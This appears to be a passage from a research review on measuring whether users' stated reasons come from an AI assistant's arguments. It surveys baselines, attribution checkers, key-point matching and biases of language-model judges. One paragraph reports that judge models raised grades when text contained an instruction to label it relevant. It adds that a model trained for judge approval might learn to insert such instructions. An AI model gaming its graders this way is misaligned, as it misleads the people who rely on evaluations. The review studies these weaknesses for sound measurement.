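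The gain also seems to depend on the setting. Demszky and colleagues applied both measures to 4,604 text chats between students and online tutors. Higher pJSD scores were weakly associated with higher student satisfaction and better ratings from the tutors' manager, while word reuse had no significant relationship with either. In the spoken lessons, word reuse predicted teaching quality slightly better than pJSD did. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating a remark aloud helps a whole class hear it, while in a chat both people can read what the other wrote. Conversations with an AI assistant are usually written chats between two parties, so the tutoring result is more relevant to them, and it counts against relying on repeated words.

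Researchers still use the measure. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) uses it to help select moments from tutoring sessions to show to the tutors.

For explanations, the equivalent would be a classifier that estimates whether an explanation and a transcript belong together. The forum posts that Atkinson and colleagues collected could provide training examples. However, such a classifier might match an explanation to the right transcript for the wrong reason. If the user had mentioned their sister during the chat, OUTSIDE would be easy to match, even though the assistant had said nothing about her. Removing the user's turns would help, but REVERSED would still score highly because a garbled version of A1 clearly belongs with A1.

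### Scoring against other people's transcripts

A designer can borrow the guessing game without training a classifier. The shuffled-transcript control works with any scorer and needs only a subtraction:

specific match = score on own transcript − average score on others' transcripts

Suppose an explanation about nuclear power scores 0.60 on its own transcript and averages 0.50 on 20 other conversations about nuclear power. Its specific match is the difference, 0.10, so most of the 0.60 is overlap that any conversation on the topic would produce. Another explanation might score only 0.40 on its own transcript but average 0.05 on the others. Its specific match of 0.35 is much better evidence that the user drew on the conversation, even though its raw score is lower.

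The spread of the other scores matters as well as their average. If 4 of the 20 are 0.60 or above, the explanation fits one in five of the other people's conversations at least as well as its own. If all 20 lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the gap between them and 0.60 is probably real, even though it is small.

The other transcripts should be on the same topic and about the same length. If the explanation is about nuclear power, conversations about gardening would give a very low baseline, and almost any explanation would look specific by comparison. The control matters most for sentence vectors, because they often give high scores even to unrelated texts. In Cao's tests, one family of encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated or nearly so.

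Deng ran a similar check, replacing the second sentence of each pair with a random one. The score of the classifier that had read both sentences together fell from above 0.90 to about 0.5. This shows that the classifier had relied on how the two sentences related, not just on the format.

A serious drawback of subtracting the baseline from each user's score is that it penalizes users who accurately cite an obvious argument such as A1. An assistant would probably make A1 in most conversations about nuclear safety, so a user who cites it accurately would score close to 1 on everyone's transcript and have a specific match near 0, despite doing what the designer asked. A user who cites an odd remark that the assistant made only once would get a much higher specific match. The control is therefore more useful for a whole dataset, where it shows how much of the average score comes from the topic,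 than for marking down individuals.

### Reasons the user already had

The shuffled control can't identify a user who knew the argument before the chat. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such cases. The researchers recorded 78 university students of German looking for differences between two versions of a drawing. Each student did this once with a classmate and once with a voice-based AI system.

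Before each dialogue, the student described one version of the scene alone. The researchers used the first of these monologues as a record of words the student could already produce. They counted a word as adopted from a partner if the partner had said it before the student did and it was missing from the monologue. They counted only the student's first use of a word and, if two partners had both used it, credited the one who said it first. They excluded very common German words, since a student could have picked them up anywhere.

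The AI introduced about 80 new words per dialogue, compared with 36 for a classmate. Students adopted 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of their classmates'. After adjusting for how much each side had said, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. A raw count of adopted words mostly reflects how much the partner talks. The same would presumably be true of adopted reasons if one assistant made three arguments and another made thirty.

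To apply this to persuasion, a designer could have users write down their view and reasons before the conversation. Suppose the user in the nuclear example writes, "I know coal is deadlier, but the waste frightens me," and afterwards gives COPY as their explanation. COPY matches A1 perfectly, but the user had already accepted most of A1, so it would be wrong to credit the assistant with introducing the idea. A2, the answer about waste, may have persuaded them instead. But the user hadn't mentioned deaths per unit of electricity, and that comparison may have given their existing belief more weight. The scorer should therefore label the reason as one the user already held, and keep that label separate from the match.

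The first-use rule also covers arguments that come up during the chat. If the user asks, "Isn't coal worse, though?" and the assistant agrees at length, the idea came from the user. A scorer that reads only the assistant's turns would miss that the user raised it first.

The scorer has to compare claims, because a baseline of single words would make it miss some new reasons and count some old ones as new. The user's earlier statement contains "coal", so the scorer would treat any later use of that word as old, even in a new argument about coal and air quality. If the user had written PARAPHRASE before the conversation and COPY afterwards, the scorer would find no words in common and credit the assistant with a reason the user already held.

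If a user's earlier statement doesn't mention an argument, that is weak evidence that the argument was new to them. The students described the drawing at length, which gave a fair sample of their vocabulary for that task, but a user who writes two sentences about nuclear power leaves out most of what they know. Asking users for the best arguments on the other side as well would bring out more of it.

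Even a good baseline leaves some doubt about where a word came from. Scheinberg and colleagues note that the drawing itself may have prompted some words that a partner said first, and they conclude that causal claims would require an experiment that controls what the partner says. In a similar experiment on users' explanations, the assistant could present A1 to a random half of users. If 30% of those users later cited A1 and 20% of the others did too, hearing it would account for about a third of the citations in the first group.

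## Attribution checkers tested on labelled claims

An attribution checker processes the user's reason and the transcript together and predicts whether the transcript supports the reason. A scorer that turns each text into a separate vector often fails to detect that a user has swapped coal and nuclear power. Researchers built attribution checkers mainly to catch invented facts in machine-written summaries and answers, and have tested them on tens of thousands of human-labelled claims.

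### Support, entailment and truth

Most checkers grew out of research on textual entailment, also called natural language inference. A text entails a statement if someone who accepted the text would normally conclude that the statement is true. Datasets for this task usually label each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Argument A1, "Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power," entails "Nuclear power is less deadly than coal for the same output" and contradicts REVERSED. "Nuclear power is cheap" is neutral because A1 has no bearing on it.

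One-way entailment is too easy a test, because a match requires the same claim. A1 also entails "Coal kills people", but a user who gives that as a reason has left out the comparison with nuclear power. Requiring entailment in both directions would be too strict, since any summary that drops a detail would fail.

Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had people judge machine-written answers, summaries and descriptions of tables by a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, describe the question as whether the source fully supports a claim. This is separate from whether the claim is true. For explanations, a handy version of the test is whether the reason would be a true statement with "according to the assistant" in front of it.

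This is difficult for language models partly because they use knowledge from outside the text. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses a claim and an article that use different names, "Red Devils" and "United", for what is probably the same football club. A model with knowledge of the nickname accepted the claim, while a person who didn't know it might have rejected it. A checker needs such knowledge to recognise that "atomic plants" are nuclear plants. But if the model's knowledge also includes the fact that oil and gas are deadlier than nuclear power, it may accept "fossil fuel" in PARAPHRASE because it is true, although the assistant mentioned only coal.

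### Preparing an explanation for the checker

Suppose a user writes, "It kills fewer people than coal, and the point about waste helped too." The program splits this into two reasons and replaces "it" with "nuclear power", so the first reason makes sense by itself.

"The point about waste" is harder, because it names a topic without making a claim. The program could look up A2 and substitute "A year's waste from one reactor fits in a few casks", but that would give the user a perfect match for a claim they never made. It is safer to resolve references only from the user's own words and label this reason too vague to check.

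Benchmarks contain few reasons that are ambiguous or impossible to verify. Seo and colleagues, for example, discarded about 42% of the claims they had collected because a language model, shown each claim alone, judged them to have one of these problems. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) kept such claims and had GPT-4 rewrite them to stand alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't make checkers more accurate. The paper suggests that models can often guess the missing context, especially when the claim and the document share it. An explanation and its transcript share a lot of context, so a checker might fill in the point about waste even if the designer hasn't asked it to.

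Splitting claims into single facts made little difference either. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, and the best small checker's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. A matching scorer still has to split explanations, because it reports the share of reasons found.

Next, the program selects passages from the assistant's turns and has the checker compare the reason with each one. A reason counts as supported if any passage supports it. Some checkers need this step because they can read only a few hundred words at once, but it causes errors when a claim draws on distant passages. Godbole and Jia split documents into pieces for a checker that could have read them whole. In 8 of 11 datasets, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of the claims whose wording came from more than one piece. Conversations like those in the study by Costello and colleagues are short enough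 for a current model to read whole.

Finally, the checker labels the reason as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "unsupported" into one label. Tang and colleagues did so because contradictions were rare in their data. A scorer for explanations should keep the two separate so that REVERSED and OUTSIDE get different labels.

Identifying the type of an error is harder than detecting one. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-4o detected 88% of erroneous claims when it only had to separate them from correct ones. When it also had to name the type, it identified 95% of extrinsic errors, which add information from outside the source, but only 51% of discourse errors, which usually involve how statements connect. The reasoning model o3 identified 39% of discourse errors. Two checkers the project trained identified over 90% of them, though on the project's own benchmark.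 A designer who wants a separate label for contradictions should therefore test that label directly.

### The main benchmark

In 2024, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label of supported or unsupported. Nearly all the claims come from language models or other text generators, and nobody inserted errors on purpose.

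They also trained a family of small checkers, MiniCheck, on artificial examples. For part of this data, they split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write a pair of sentences for each fact, which supported the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences. If one sentence was left out, the document usually no longer supported the claim. To do well on these examples, a checker had to verify every fact and combine information from different sentences.

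The benchmark measures balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. The best MiniCheck model scored 74.7%, compared with 61.4% for the same base model trained on a standard entailment dataset. GPT-4 scored 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost.

The current version has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims, about 78% of them supported. One dataset supplies more than half the claims, so the leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the results. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general open model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average in mid-November 2026 was 79.5%, by a model called nimble-v4-max. This model averages 78.4% on the ten original datasets, only about three points above GPT-4's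 2024 result.

Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, a product that their company sells. It combines three commercial models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. They regard it as tied with nimble-v4-max, since their 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. Their breakdown of errors is more useful than the ranking. Here "single model" means one of the three, used alone:

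| Source of the claims | Supported claims accepted: single model | Supported claims accepted: GauntletScore | Unsupported claims rejected: single model | Unsupported claims rejected: GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets | 89% | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Summaries of interviews | 98% | 91% | 47% | 58% |
| Summaries of meetings | 97% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 77% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
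| Wikipedia sentences | 88% | 71% | 83% | 93% |

The interviews and meetings most resemble a conversation with an assistant. On the interviews, the single model rarely rejected a supported claim, but it accepted more than half of the unsupported ones.

How much harm this does depends on how often users invent reasons. Suppose 80 of 100 reasons come from the transcript and the other 20 are invented. At the interview rates, the single model would accept 78 of the 80 and about 11 of the 20, so roughly one in eight accepted reasons would be invented. With the same checker, about a third of accepted reasons would be invented if users had made up half of all reasons.

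Some of these apparent failures may be mistakes in the human labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in this benchmark, and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. In their sample of interview claims, the number clearly unsupported fell from 50 to 31. Checkers may therefore miss invented claims less often than the table suggests.

After these corrections, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth in their ranking, behind several general models. But the procedure may have favoured general models. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with it and three language-model judges had then approved that model's reasoning. This process would have missed mistakes that language models share with the original annotators.

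Two checkers with similar averages may also disagree about individual claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a MiniCheck model that scored about one point higher. In 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Replacing one checker with the other could therefore change the result for many users while barely changing the average score.

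### When wording and meaning point in different directions

A checker that reads both texts together can still rely on shared words. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on earlier paraphrase data got fewer than 40% of pairs right in PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with high word overlap. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%, but models that couldn't relate distant words still failed after the extra training.

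Godbole and Jia tested five checkers for the same weakness, including GPT-4 Turbo and three MiniCheck models. They grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the document. Among the summaries and long answers that copied the most, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document. A matching score with this weakness would overrate garbled copies of the arguments and underrate reasons that people give in their own words.

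Newer systems still make both kinds of error. Hobbs and Hinson examined multi-sentence news summaries where GauntletScore caught a mistake that the single model missed. Most of the mistakes were small, such as two swapped sides or a wrong quantity. Eight of the 15 corrected verdicts came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which supports splitting explanations more strongly than the 2024 results do.

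This strictness leads GauntletScore to reject supported claims, as the last two rows of the table show. It accepted only 65% of the supported one-sentence news summaries, which paraphrase heavily. In a sample of its errors on Wikipedia sentences, it had mostly rejected sentences over fair paraphrasing or trivial missing details. AI agents classified these errors and nobody checked their work, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

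A designer can test for these problems by writing a swapped, a negated and a faithfully reworded version of each of the assistant's own arguments. The reworded versions should share as few words as possible with the original. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) chose its paraphrases this way. A checker that accepts the swapped versions and rejects the reworded ones is relying on word overlap.

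### Matching opinions to key points

A checker trained on fact-checking data learns to require support for every detail. People compress and generalise when they give reasons, so a looser standard may suit explanations better. Key point analysis, which sorts opinions under a short list of points, uses a looser standard. In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, Van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2024) match an opinion to a point if the point summarises the opinion or captures its essence, and both take the same side. For explanations, the assistant's arguments would serve as the points and the user's reasons as the opinions.

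Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) built a dataset for this task in *From Arguments to Key Points*, using opinions on 28 topics. A professional debater wrote up to seven points for each side without seeing the opinions, and eight annotators then marked which points each opinion expressed. An opinion and a point counted as a match if at least 60% of the annotators marked the pair, and as a non-match if at most 15% did. The researchers dropped everything in between, leaving 24,093 pairs, about a fifth of them matches. In one match, the opinion was that forcing people to retire at a certain age "creates an experience drain", and the point was that mandatory retirement "decreases institutional knowledge". The two phrases share no words, much like A1 and PARAPHRASE.

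Bar-Haim and colleagues trained the language model BERT on these pairs and, separately, on large entailment datasets. They tested both versions on topics that weren't in the key point training data and measured F1:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on key point pairs | 0.684 |
| BERT trained on entailment pairs | 0.526 |
| BERT sentence vectors, without training for the task | 0.403 |
| Random guesses | 0.203 |

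Training on entailment first and then on key points brought no further improvement. The comparison suggests that expressing the same point differs from entailment, and that a designer shouldn't assume a good fact checker will match opinions well. Part of the gap probably arose because the first model had learned this dataset's labelling patterns. The models are also old, and current ones may do better with either kind of training.

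Shared wording caused errors here too. The trained model gave a high score to two texts with nearly the same conclusion but different conditions. One would let women fight if they are strong enough, and the other would let them serve in combat if they choose to. The model also missed matches that required background knowledge, such as the one between the argument that a free press is part of democracy and the argument that government money could bias reporting.

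People also find the task difficult. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate expert later agreed with the final labels at 0.82, but the researchers had already removed the doubtful pairs. A scorer has to handle doubtful cases too, because every user needs a score.

For a 2021 competition on this task, Friedman, Dankin and colleagues added three topics and kept doubtful pairs under the label "undecided" (*Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task*, 2021). They scored every system twice, counting these pairs first as wrong and then as right. Many systems did well on the lenient score, and the strict score separated them more clearly. Reporting a similar range for an individual explanation would also be more honest than forcing every reason to 0 or 1.

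Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, had people recheck the labels for those three topics. The annotators thought only 68% of the opinions assigned to a point expressed its reasoning. On one topic, they also found a suitable point for about two thirds of the opinions the dataset lists as unmatched. Only one person checked the assignments for each topic, and the figure varied from 59% to 83%, so some of the disagreement may be personal judgement. Groupings by a language model did better, at 86%, but the model had written its own points to suit the opinions, whereas a scorer has to use the arguments the assistant actually made.

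### COPY, REVERSED and PARAPHRASE

All three explanations are single claims that make sense without context, so they go straight to the classification step. COPY should pass any checker. Seo and colleagues removed claims that repeated the document almost word for word, because such claims were too easy to be informative.

REVERSED shares most of its word pairs with A1, so it belongs with the high-overlap claims that checkers in the 2025 study often wrongly accepted. But those claims typically had a small error in otherwise accurate text, while REVERSED gets its only point backwards. A current checker would probably reject it, but would be more likely to miss the same swap in a long explanation checked as a whole.

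PARAPHRASE shares no word pairs with A1, and checkers tend to reject such claims. A strict checker could fairly reject it for changing coal to "fossil fuel", while someone matching key points would presumably accept it because it captures the essence of A1. "Atomic plants cost fewer lives than burning coal for the same energy" should pass under either standard, and a checker that rejects it is penalizing the user's wording.

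### Reasons that fact-checking data rarely contains

A user may write only "coal deaths, mainly", which could be short for A1 or REVERSED. The user became less afraid of nuclear power, so A1 is the likelier reading, but a checker that relies on this credits the user with a comparison they didn't write. Asking for a full sentence would settle which one they meant.

Another user might join two arguments and write, "Even counting the waste, nuclear power kills fewer people than coal." The assistant compared deaths in A1 and gave the volume of waste in A2, but never mentioned deaths caused by waste. A checker that compares the reason with one argument at a time should find that neither is enough. One that processes the whole transcript may combine the two and count the user's own conclusion as a match. Splitting the reason into parts doesn't solve this, because the new idea is the connection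 between them. Drawing that conclusion is also a sign that the user thought about the arguments, so "inferred from A1 and A2" would be a fairer label than a plain match or a zero.

Very general reasons cause the opposite problem. Almost any conversation in which an assistant defends nuclear power supports "Nuclear power is safer than I thought". Friedman and colleagues warned that systems could earn high matching scores by producing very general, uninformative points, and they had people judge the quality of the points separately. In the recheck by Shi and Cocarascu, an annotator merged three points about vaccination, including that it protects others and stops diseases spreading, into "Child vaccination saves lives". A general reason can cover specific arguments in the same way. The shuffled-transcript control would flag such a reason, but it would also flag an obvious argument like A1,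 so the scorer needs a separate rating of how specific the reason is.

Assistants also describe views they don't hold. Suppose the assistant says, "Critics argue that one accident could make a whole region uninhabitable", and then disputes this. If a user later gives this claim as a reason, a checker may find the words in the transcript and label the reason supported. The assistant never used the claim to support its conclusion, so the reason shouldn't match.

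Tang and colleagues give a similar example from an interview about airlines. One speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are outside their control. The other accepts this excuse for weather but rejects it for labour. A machine-written summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both, which is wrong about the weather. To catch this error, a checker has to track who holds which view.

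A designer could put "The assistant argued that" in front of every reason before checking it, so that a view the assistant only reported should fail the check. Partial concessions would still be hard to check. If the assistant answers the critics with "Serious accidents do happen, but very rarely", a user who cites only the first half repeats something the assistant said but omits the part that supported its conclusion.

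## Controlled tests of language-model judges

If the scorer is a general language model, a designer can write a plain-language rule for handling reported views and half-quoted concessions. The designer can't know beforehand how the model will apply the rule, so researchers test such judges by changing one feature of a text and checking whether the grade changes.

### What the judge receives and returns

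The judge receives a prompt containing the transcript with numbered turns, the user's explanation, and a rubric, which is the set of rules for grading. For the nuclear example, a rubric could ask three things about each reason:

1. Did the assistant make this claim in support of its own conclusion? A view that it only reported doesn't count.
2. If so, where? Copy the sentence word for word and give the number of the turn.
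3. Does the user state the claim correctly? Different wording is fine, but a reversed comparison is an error.

A good judge would respond to PARAPHRASE by quoting A1, giving its turn number and grading the reason as a match. It would return no quotation for OUTSIDE. Designers usually ask for the answers in a fixed format so that a program can read them.

A plain text search can confirm that the assistant wrote the quotation, which catches quotations that the judge made up or took from the user's turns. The search can't confirm that the quotation supports the reason. If a judge wrongly accepts REVERSED and cites A1, the quotation still passes the search. Even a correct match doesn't show whether A1 persuaded the user, which language models are poor at working out.

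### One overall grade or a decision on each reason

A designer could also ask for a single grade for the whole explanation. This requires fewer judgments, but a good impression of one part may affect the grade for the rest. In the nuclear example, a fluent copy of A1 might raise the grade of a muddled reason next to it. Psychologists call this a halo effect. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges decide on one criterion at a time in its main runs.

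Language-model judges also seem to agree more with people when they make yes-or-no decisions. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded reports by AI research agents against a list of criteria. With yes-or-no grades, their agreement with human graders was between 0.72 and 0.76 on macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label. With a third grade for partial credit, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the drop would happen anyway because three labels give more ways to disagree than two.

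A rubric's criteria seem to matter more than its format. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave a judge the same six checks as a yes-or-no list, as one paragraph, and as a set of scores from 1 to 5. In all three formats, the judge passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports and caught every flaw. When the prompt gave no criteria, and so no instruction to check for completeness, judges were very lenient. Claude Sonnet passed every report that had left out a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them.

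In the same paper, a report had to pass every check on a list, and a list written by a model instead of by hand passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. Under such a rule, small errors add up quickly as the list gets longer. If each of twelve independent checks passes 90% of correct reports, only 28% pass them all. The share of reasons found avoids this problem because it averages the decisions, so one wrong decision removes only part of the user's score.

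Splitting a judge's task into steps doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 agreed better with a human marker when it marked answers directly than when a pipeline split the marking into steps. But separate decisions show where a judge goes wrong. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test in which the judge's recall was 0.70 for brevity and 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that an overall score would hide. Separate decisions about a user's stated reasons might likewise show that a judge catches invented reasons but misses reversed ones.

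The designer needs human labels to find that out. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, finds that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between graders and people more than anything else. Comparing judges with one another can't replace human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an automatic procedure clarified the parts of a rubric on which several judges disagreed. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

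### Words without the meaning, and meaning without the words

In the most relevant experiment on wording, Yu, Li and colleagues (*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, 2026) had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query. The passages came from two public collections, where human assessors had already graded them from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The judges were four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

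In one setting the judge answered only "relevant" or "not relevant". In another it used all four grades. The table shows how often its label was higher or lower than the human one, with the range across the two collections:

| Judge | Too high, yes/no | Too low, yes/no | Too high, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3 billion) | 19% | 6–11% | 50–51% |
| Gemma (4 billion) | 38–45% | 2–4% | 62–67% |
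| Mistral (7 billion) | 22% | 4–7% | 54–55% |
| Qwen (8 billion) | 21–23% | 3–6% | 45–47% |

Most of the judges' errors were labels that were too high. The table's yes/no columns understate the share of irrelevant passages that judges accepted, because they count all passages, including relevant ones, which can't be labelled too high.

The judges' confidence did not help identify their errors. In the yes/no setting, every model gave its answers an average probability above 95%, whether they were right or wrong.

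With four grades, the judges typically erred by grading an irrelevant passage as somewhat relevant. When Yu and colleagues converted these grades to yes or no, counting 0 and 1 as "no", the judges overrated fewer passages than when they answered yes or no directly. This somewhat weakens the case for yes-or-no grading. A judge that can answer "same topic, but a different claim" can use that answer for near misses, and the program can count it as no match.

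To find out what drove the high grades, the researchers took passages that both the assessors and the models had called irrelevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they had three versions:

- **Meaning only:** a sentence saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives. It answers the query without using its words.
- **Words only:** a sentence saying that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. It uses the words but doesn't answer the query.
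- **The query itself:** "do goldfish grow."

With the meaning-only sentence, most models gave grades of 1 or 2, and rarely 3. Yu and colleagues take this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. That is probably too harsh for grades of 2. On the version of the scale used in a similar study, a 2 means that the answer is hidden among unrelated material, which accurately describes these passages. A grade of 1 is an error, because it means the passage doesn't answer the query.

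The words-only sentence should not have changed the grades, but some models gave higher grades when it was added. Gemma graded these passages about as high as those with a real answer, while Qwen still mostly gave them 0. Adding the query had the largest effect. Gemma then graded most of the irrelevant passages as perfectly relevant, but Mistral's and Qwen's grades changed fairly little.

The four judges also gave passages lower grades after another model had summarised them. The model that wrote the summaries also checked that they had kept their meaning, so some may have lost a relevant detail. Still, lower grades for shorter text are a concern when scoring explanations, which are often only a sentence or two long. Changing sentences from active to passive or back made little difference to the grades.

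### Keyword stuffing in earlier models

The result for added queries confirms an earlier finding. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 4,222 passages. The best models did well by the usual measure, with GPT-4o agreeing with the human assessors about as often as people agree with each other.

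The models' errors leaned toward accepting too many passages, though. People judged 33% of the passages relevant, while one model, Command-R+, accepted 84% with the simplest prompt. Passages that the models wrongly accepted also contained more of the query's words than those they correctly rejected. For GPT-4o, the averages were 81% and 71% of the query's words.

That difference could have had other causes, so Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages. These words strongly influenced the models' grades even when the rest of the passage had nothing to do with the query. Some models also gave higher grades when a passage contained an instruction to label it relevant. A user could add such an instruction to an explanation, and a model trained to earn high grades from a judge might learn to do the same.

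### Turning the search test into a test of explanations

In a matching test, the assistant's argument would take the place of the query and the user's explanation the place of the passage. A designer could start with an explanation that deserves no credit, such as OUTSIDE, the remark about the user's sister, and add one sentence at a time:

| Added sentence | Correct grade for that sentence |
|---|---|
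| "Atomic plants cost fewer lives than burning coal for the same energy." | Match with A1 |
| "Coal, people, electricity and nuclear power all came up." | No match |
| "We discussed whether coal kills more people than nuclear power." | No match |
| "Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power." | Match with A1, marked as an echo |
| "Nuclear power kills far more people per unit of electricity than coal." | Contradiction of A1 |

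The first two rows correspond to the meaning-only and words-only sentences.

A judge that rewards a repeated query has made a mistake, because repeating a question gives the reader no information. But a user who repeats A1 has stated a claim in full, so the search experiments don't show that judges are wrong to accept COPY. A sentence that says only what the conversation discussed is closer to a repeated query. Neither study tested a reversed claim, so the last row needs its own trial.

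Each added sentence should appear in many explanations and at different positions. Yu and colleagues put theirs at the beginning because earlier work had found the strongest effect there, so their results may overstate the effect of a stray phrase in the middle of a text.

Telling an overly generous judge to be strict can make its grading much worse. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested a short "strict grader" introduction on 17 open models marking a computer vision exam. For 14 of them, the average error rose to at least 8 points out of 35, and three stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the damage, not the stern tone. The sentence "never give partial credit" alone made two of three models stop grading. Naming the specific error to reject, as the sample rubric does with reversed comparisons, is probably safer than telling the judge to be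 strict in general.

### A law exam where overlap earned less credit

A newer model with a detailed rubric gave a different result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of German legal reasoning in which people and language models write full solutions to exam cases. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, an expert's reference solution and the solution to be graded. It scores ten qualities, such as finding the right legal issues and applying the law to the facts, for a total out of 100. The prompt forbids giving points for buzzwords alone.

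The researchers tested this judge on 45 solutions, 30 by people (half of them with AI help) and 15 by language models. Three human reviewers graded each solution without knowing who had written it. The judge's grades correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76. Its typical error was large, at 10.8 points out of 100, but the reviewers' own highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

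Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge favoured solutions worded like the reference. For each solution, they subtracted the average human grade from the judge's grade and correlated the difference with the solution's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference by counting shared runs of words. The correlation was −0.54, and two other overlap measures gave −0.44 and −0.43. Compared with people, the judge gave less credit to solutions with high overlap, the opposite of what favouring similar wording should have produced.

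The negative correlation is good news, but it has another possible explanation. A judge that ignored wording but avoided extreme grades would grade good solutions lower than people did and poor ones higher. Good solutions also tended to overlap more with the reference, since BLEU and the human grade correlated at 0.70. The judge's grades would therefore fall relative to the reviewers' as overlap rose, even if overlap had no effect on the judge. The correlation is consistent with both this explanation and a real reluctance to reward shared wording. Nagl and colleagues also caution that 45 solutions can show the direction of a relationship but not its precise size.

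No one in this study copied the reference either. The benchmark's creators had written it for the benchmark and not yet published it. The overlap presumably came from statutes and standard legal phrases that any competent solution contains. But a user explaining a change of view has just read the assistant's arguments and can paste them, so the result can't show how GPT-5.4-mini would grade COPY.

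The judge's grades were also less reliable for solutions written by language models, where their correlation with the reviewers' grades fell to 0.64. Some users will have a chatbot write their explanation, so a designer should check agreement on such texts separately.

### Choosing between two texts

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied overlap differently in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They gave nine models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, an article and two summaries, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which summary was better. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and the prompt for the model summaries asked for about 100 words, to reduce any advantage from length. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only preferences that stayed the same.

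The judges rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of them preferred the machine's summary most strongly when it shared few words with the human one. As the two summaries became more alike, this preference weakened and the judges increasingly chose by position, with larger models tending to choose whichever summary came last.

The preference has to fade as two texts become nearly identical, because there is little left to prefer, so this pattern is not necessarily a bias against overlap. Fang and colleagues also had no human ratings of quality, and some of the machine summaries may have been better. Their results are stronger evidence about comparing texts in pairs than about overlap. Yu and colleagues found the same instability with passages. Their judges reversed their choice in 24 to 45% of pairs when the order changed, although the choices that stayed the same were right 85 to 93%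 of the time.

Position bias is a reason not to compute a matching score by ranking users' explanations against each other. COPY and REVERSED contain exactly the same words, so a judge that chooses by position when texts look alike may do so on this pair, where the difference matters most. Grading each explanation separately against the transcript avoids this problem.

### Why the results differ

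| Study | Judges | Task and rubric | Grading | Effect of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Four open models, 3–8 billion parameters | Does a passage answer a query? General relevance scale | Single and in pairs | The query's words raised grades, most of all for Gemma |
| Alaofi and colleagues | Nine models, up to GPT-4o | The same task, with a similar scale | Single | The query's words raised grades |
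| Nagl and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Law exam, ten criteria and a reference solution | Single | Less credit than from human graders |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine models, mostly 1–12 billion parameters | Which summary is best? No criteria | In pairs | Less preference for machine summaries as overlap rose |

Model size may explain part of the difference between judges, but it can't explain all of it. In the search study, the largest model, Qwen, resisted the words-only sentence, but the smallest, Llama, overrated far fewer passages than Gemma in the yes/no setting. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models of its time, yet the passages it wrongly accepted still contained more of the query's words.

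The rubrics also differ. A relevance scale may lead a judge to give some credit for being on topic, while the law rubric requires particular steps of reasoning and includes a warning against buzzwords. This difference could explain much of the contrast, since *Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that judges are lenient about whatever the rubric leaves out.

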